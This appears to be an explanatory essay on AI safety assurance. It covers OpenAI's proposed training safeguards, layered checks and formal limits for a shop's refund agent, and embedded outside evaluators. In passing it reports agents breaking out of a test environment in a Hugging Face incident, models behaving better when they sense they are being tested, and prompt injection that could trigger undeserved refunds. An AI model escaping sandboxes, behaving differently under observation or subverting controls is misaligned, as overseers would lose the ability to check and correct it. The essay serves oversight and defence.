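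In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for much more than test scores. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures including repeated attacks on the sandbox, live monitoring with high recall, and records of agents' activity that nobody can edit later. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model detects that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than usual. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run.

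The proposal covers only this type of training, not deployment, so it would not apply to the shop even if it became law. OpenAI also wrote it for itself, while under heavy pressure over its agents' break-ins. Still, like the NIST drafts, the international guide, the EU code and SB-53, the proposal does not treat a toolkit's report as sufficient by itself.

### Layers of imperfect checks

OpenAI argues for layering safeguards because if one fails, others can still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. It says the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its agents broke out of a test environment, showed why sandboxing alone is not enough for very capable models. OpenAI now monitors those models in most settings and requires a safety review before each new stage of use.

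This approach suits the assistant's replies. Suppose 2% of 20,000 replies a month give a wrong deadline, and an output rail catches 80% of them. That leaves 80 misled customers a month. If the shop promises to honour any deadline the assistant states, and each mistake costs it an $80 refund, it pays at most $6,400 a month. Customers whom the assistant wrongly turned away need a different safeguard, such as a link to a member of staff in every refusal. Whether $6,400 is acceptable is a business decision, but the harm is limited and the shop can repair it.

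Layers help much less when they share a cause of failure. For example, an outdated policy in the search index can cause errors in the model, the output rail and the judge. A safety case should list what the layers have in common, including the model provider, the policy document and the packages installed on the same machine.

Hidden instructions are another weak point. François and colleagues named limited defences against prompt injection in agents as a significant gap in safety tools in 2025. Several injection detectors would make the shop less likely to issue an undeserved refund, but the developer couldn't justify a figure for how much they reduce that risk against a determined attacker.

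### Exact rules and formal proof

Rashie argues that a filter that stops 99.9% of forbidden trades can't satisfy a rule that demands control over all of them. For example, software without a firm limit lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Rashie proposes assuming that an attacker has already taken over the language model, and securing the point where the model's actions take effect.

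This reasoning is right for the refund limit, and `pay_refund` already works this way. Formal checks are also fast enough. Rashie cites an average of five microseconds to check an access request against a formal model, although that figure comes from tests of Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, not from Rashie's own system.

The rule's inputs can be false even if the policy was translated correctly. If the model fills in the `unworn` field from what the customer typed, the proof depends on the customer telling the truth. Rashie's claim of "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" is therefore too strong for any rule whose facts come from a conversation.

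Exact rules can still limit the damage when a judgement they can't make goes wrong. The developer could have `pay_refund` stop automatic payments for the day once they total $2,000 and send later requests to staff. Attackers could then take at most $2,000 a day between them, although no detector can tell how many will succeed. On a busy day after Christmas, some honest customers would have to wait until morning. That is a delay worth accepting, because the rule replaces the weakest claim in the table with one that doesn't depend on what attackers think of next.

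### Assessors with deep access

With both layered checks and exact rules, the developer judges the evidence. The third position is that outsiders should judge it, and that they need to see much more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo offers this kind of evaluation, so it benefits if companies agree.

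In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that provides for independent assessment of safety controls. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

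Critics compared this with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessment teams' members and chooses which staff they may talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm many of the restrictions.

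Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are better than its access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, so readers can at least learn where the evidence is limited.

Access doesn't guarantee a thorough assessment. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's.

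The shop can't host six researchers for four months, but it could pay an experienced developer from another company for two days. A reviewer with only the test report could check the arithmetic. With access to the code and the payment provider's records, she could look for refunds that never went through `pay_refund`. Such refunds would defeat the second claim in the table and wouldn't appear in any toolkit's log. She could also pick 100 refunds herself and compare each with its order, so that the shop doesn't choose the evidence.

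The reviewer should also ask for the model provider's usage records. The UK AI Security Institute lists a way to audit calls to model providers among the requirements for serious evaluation. If the shop reports one clean run of 300 conversations but the records show enough traffic for ten such runs, the reviewer can ask about the other nine.
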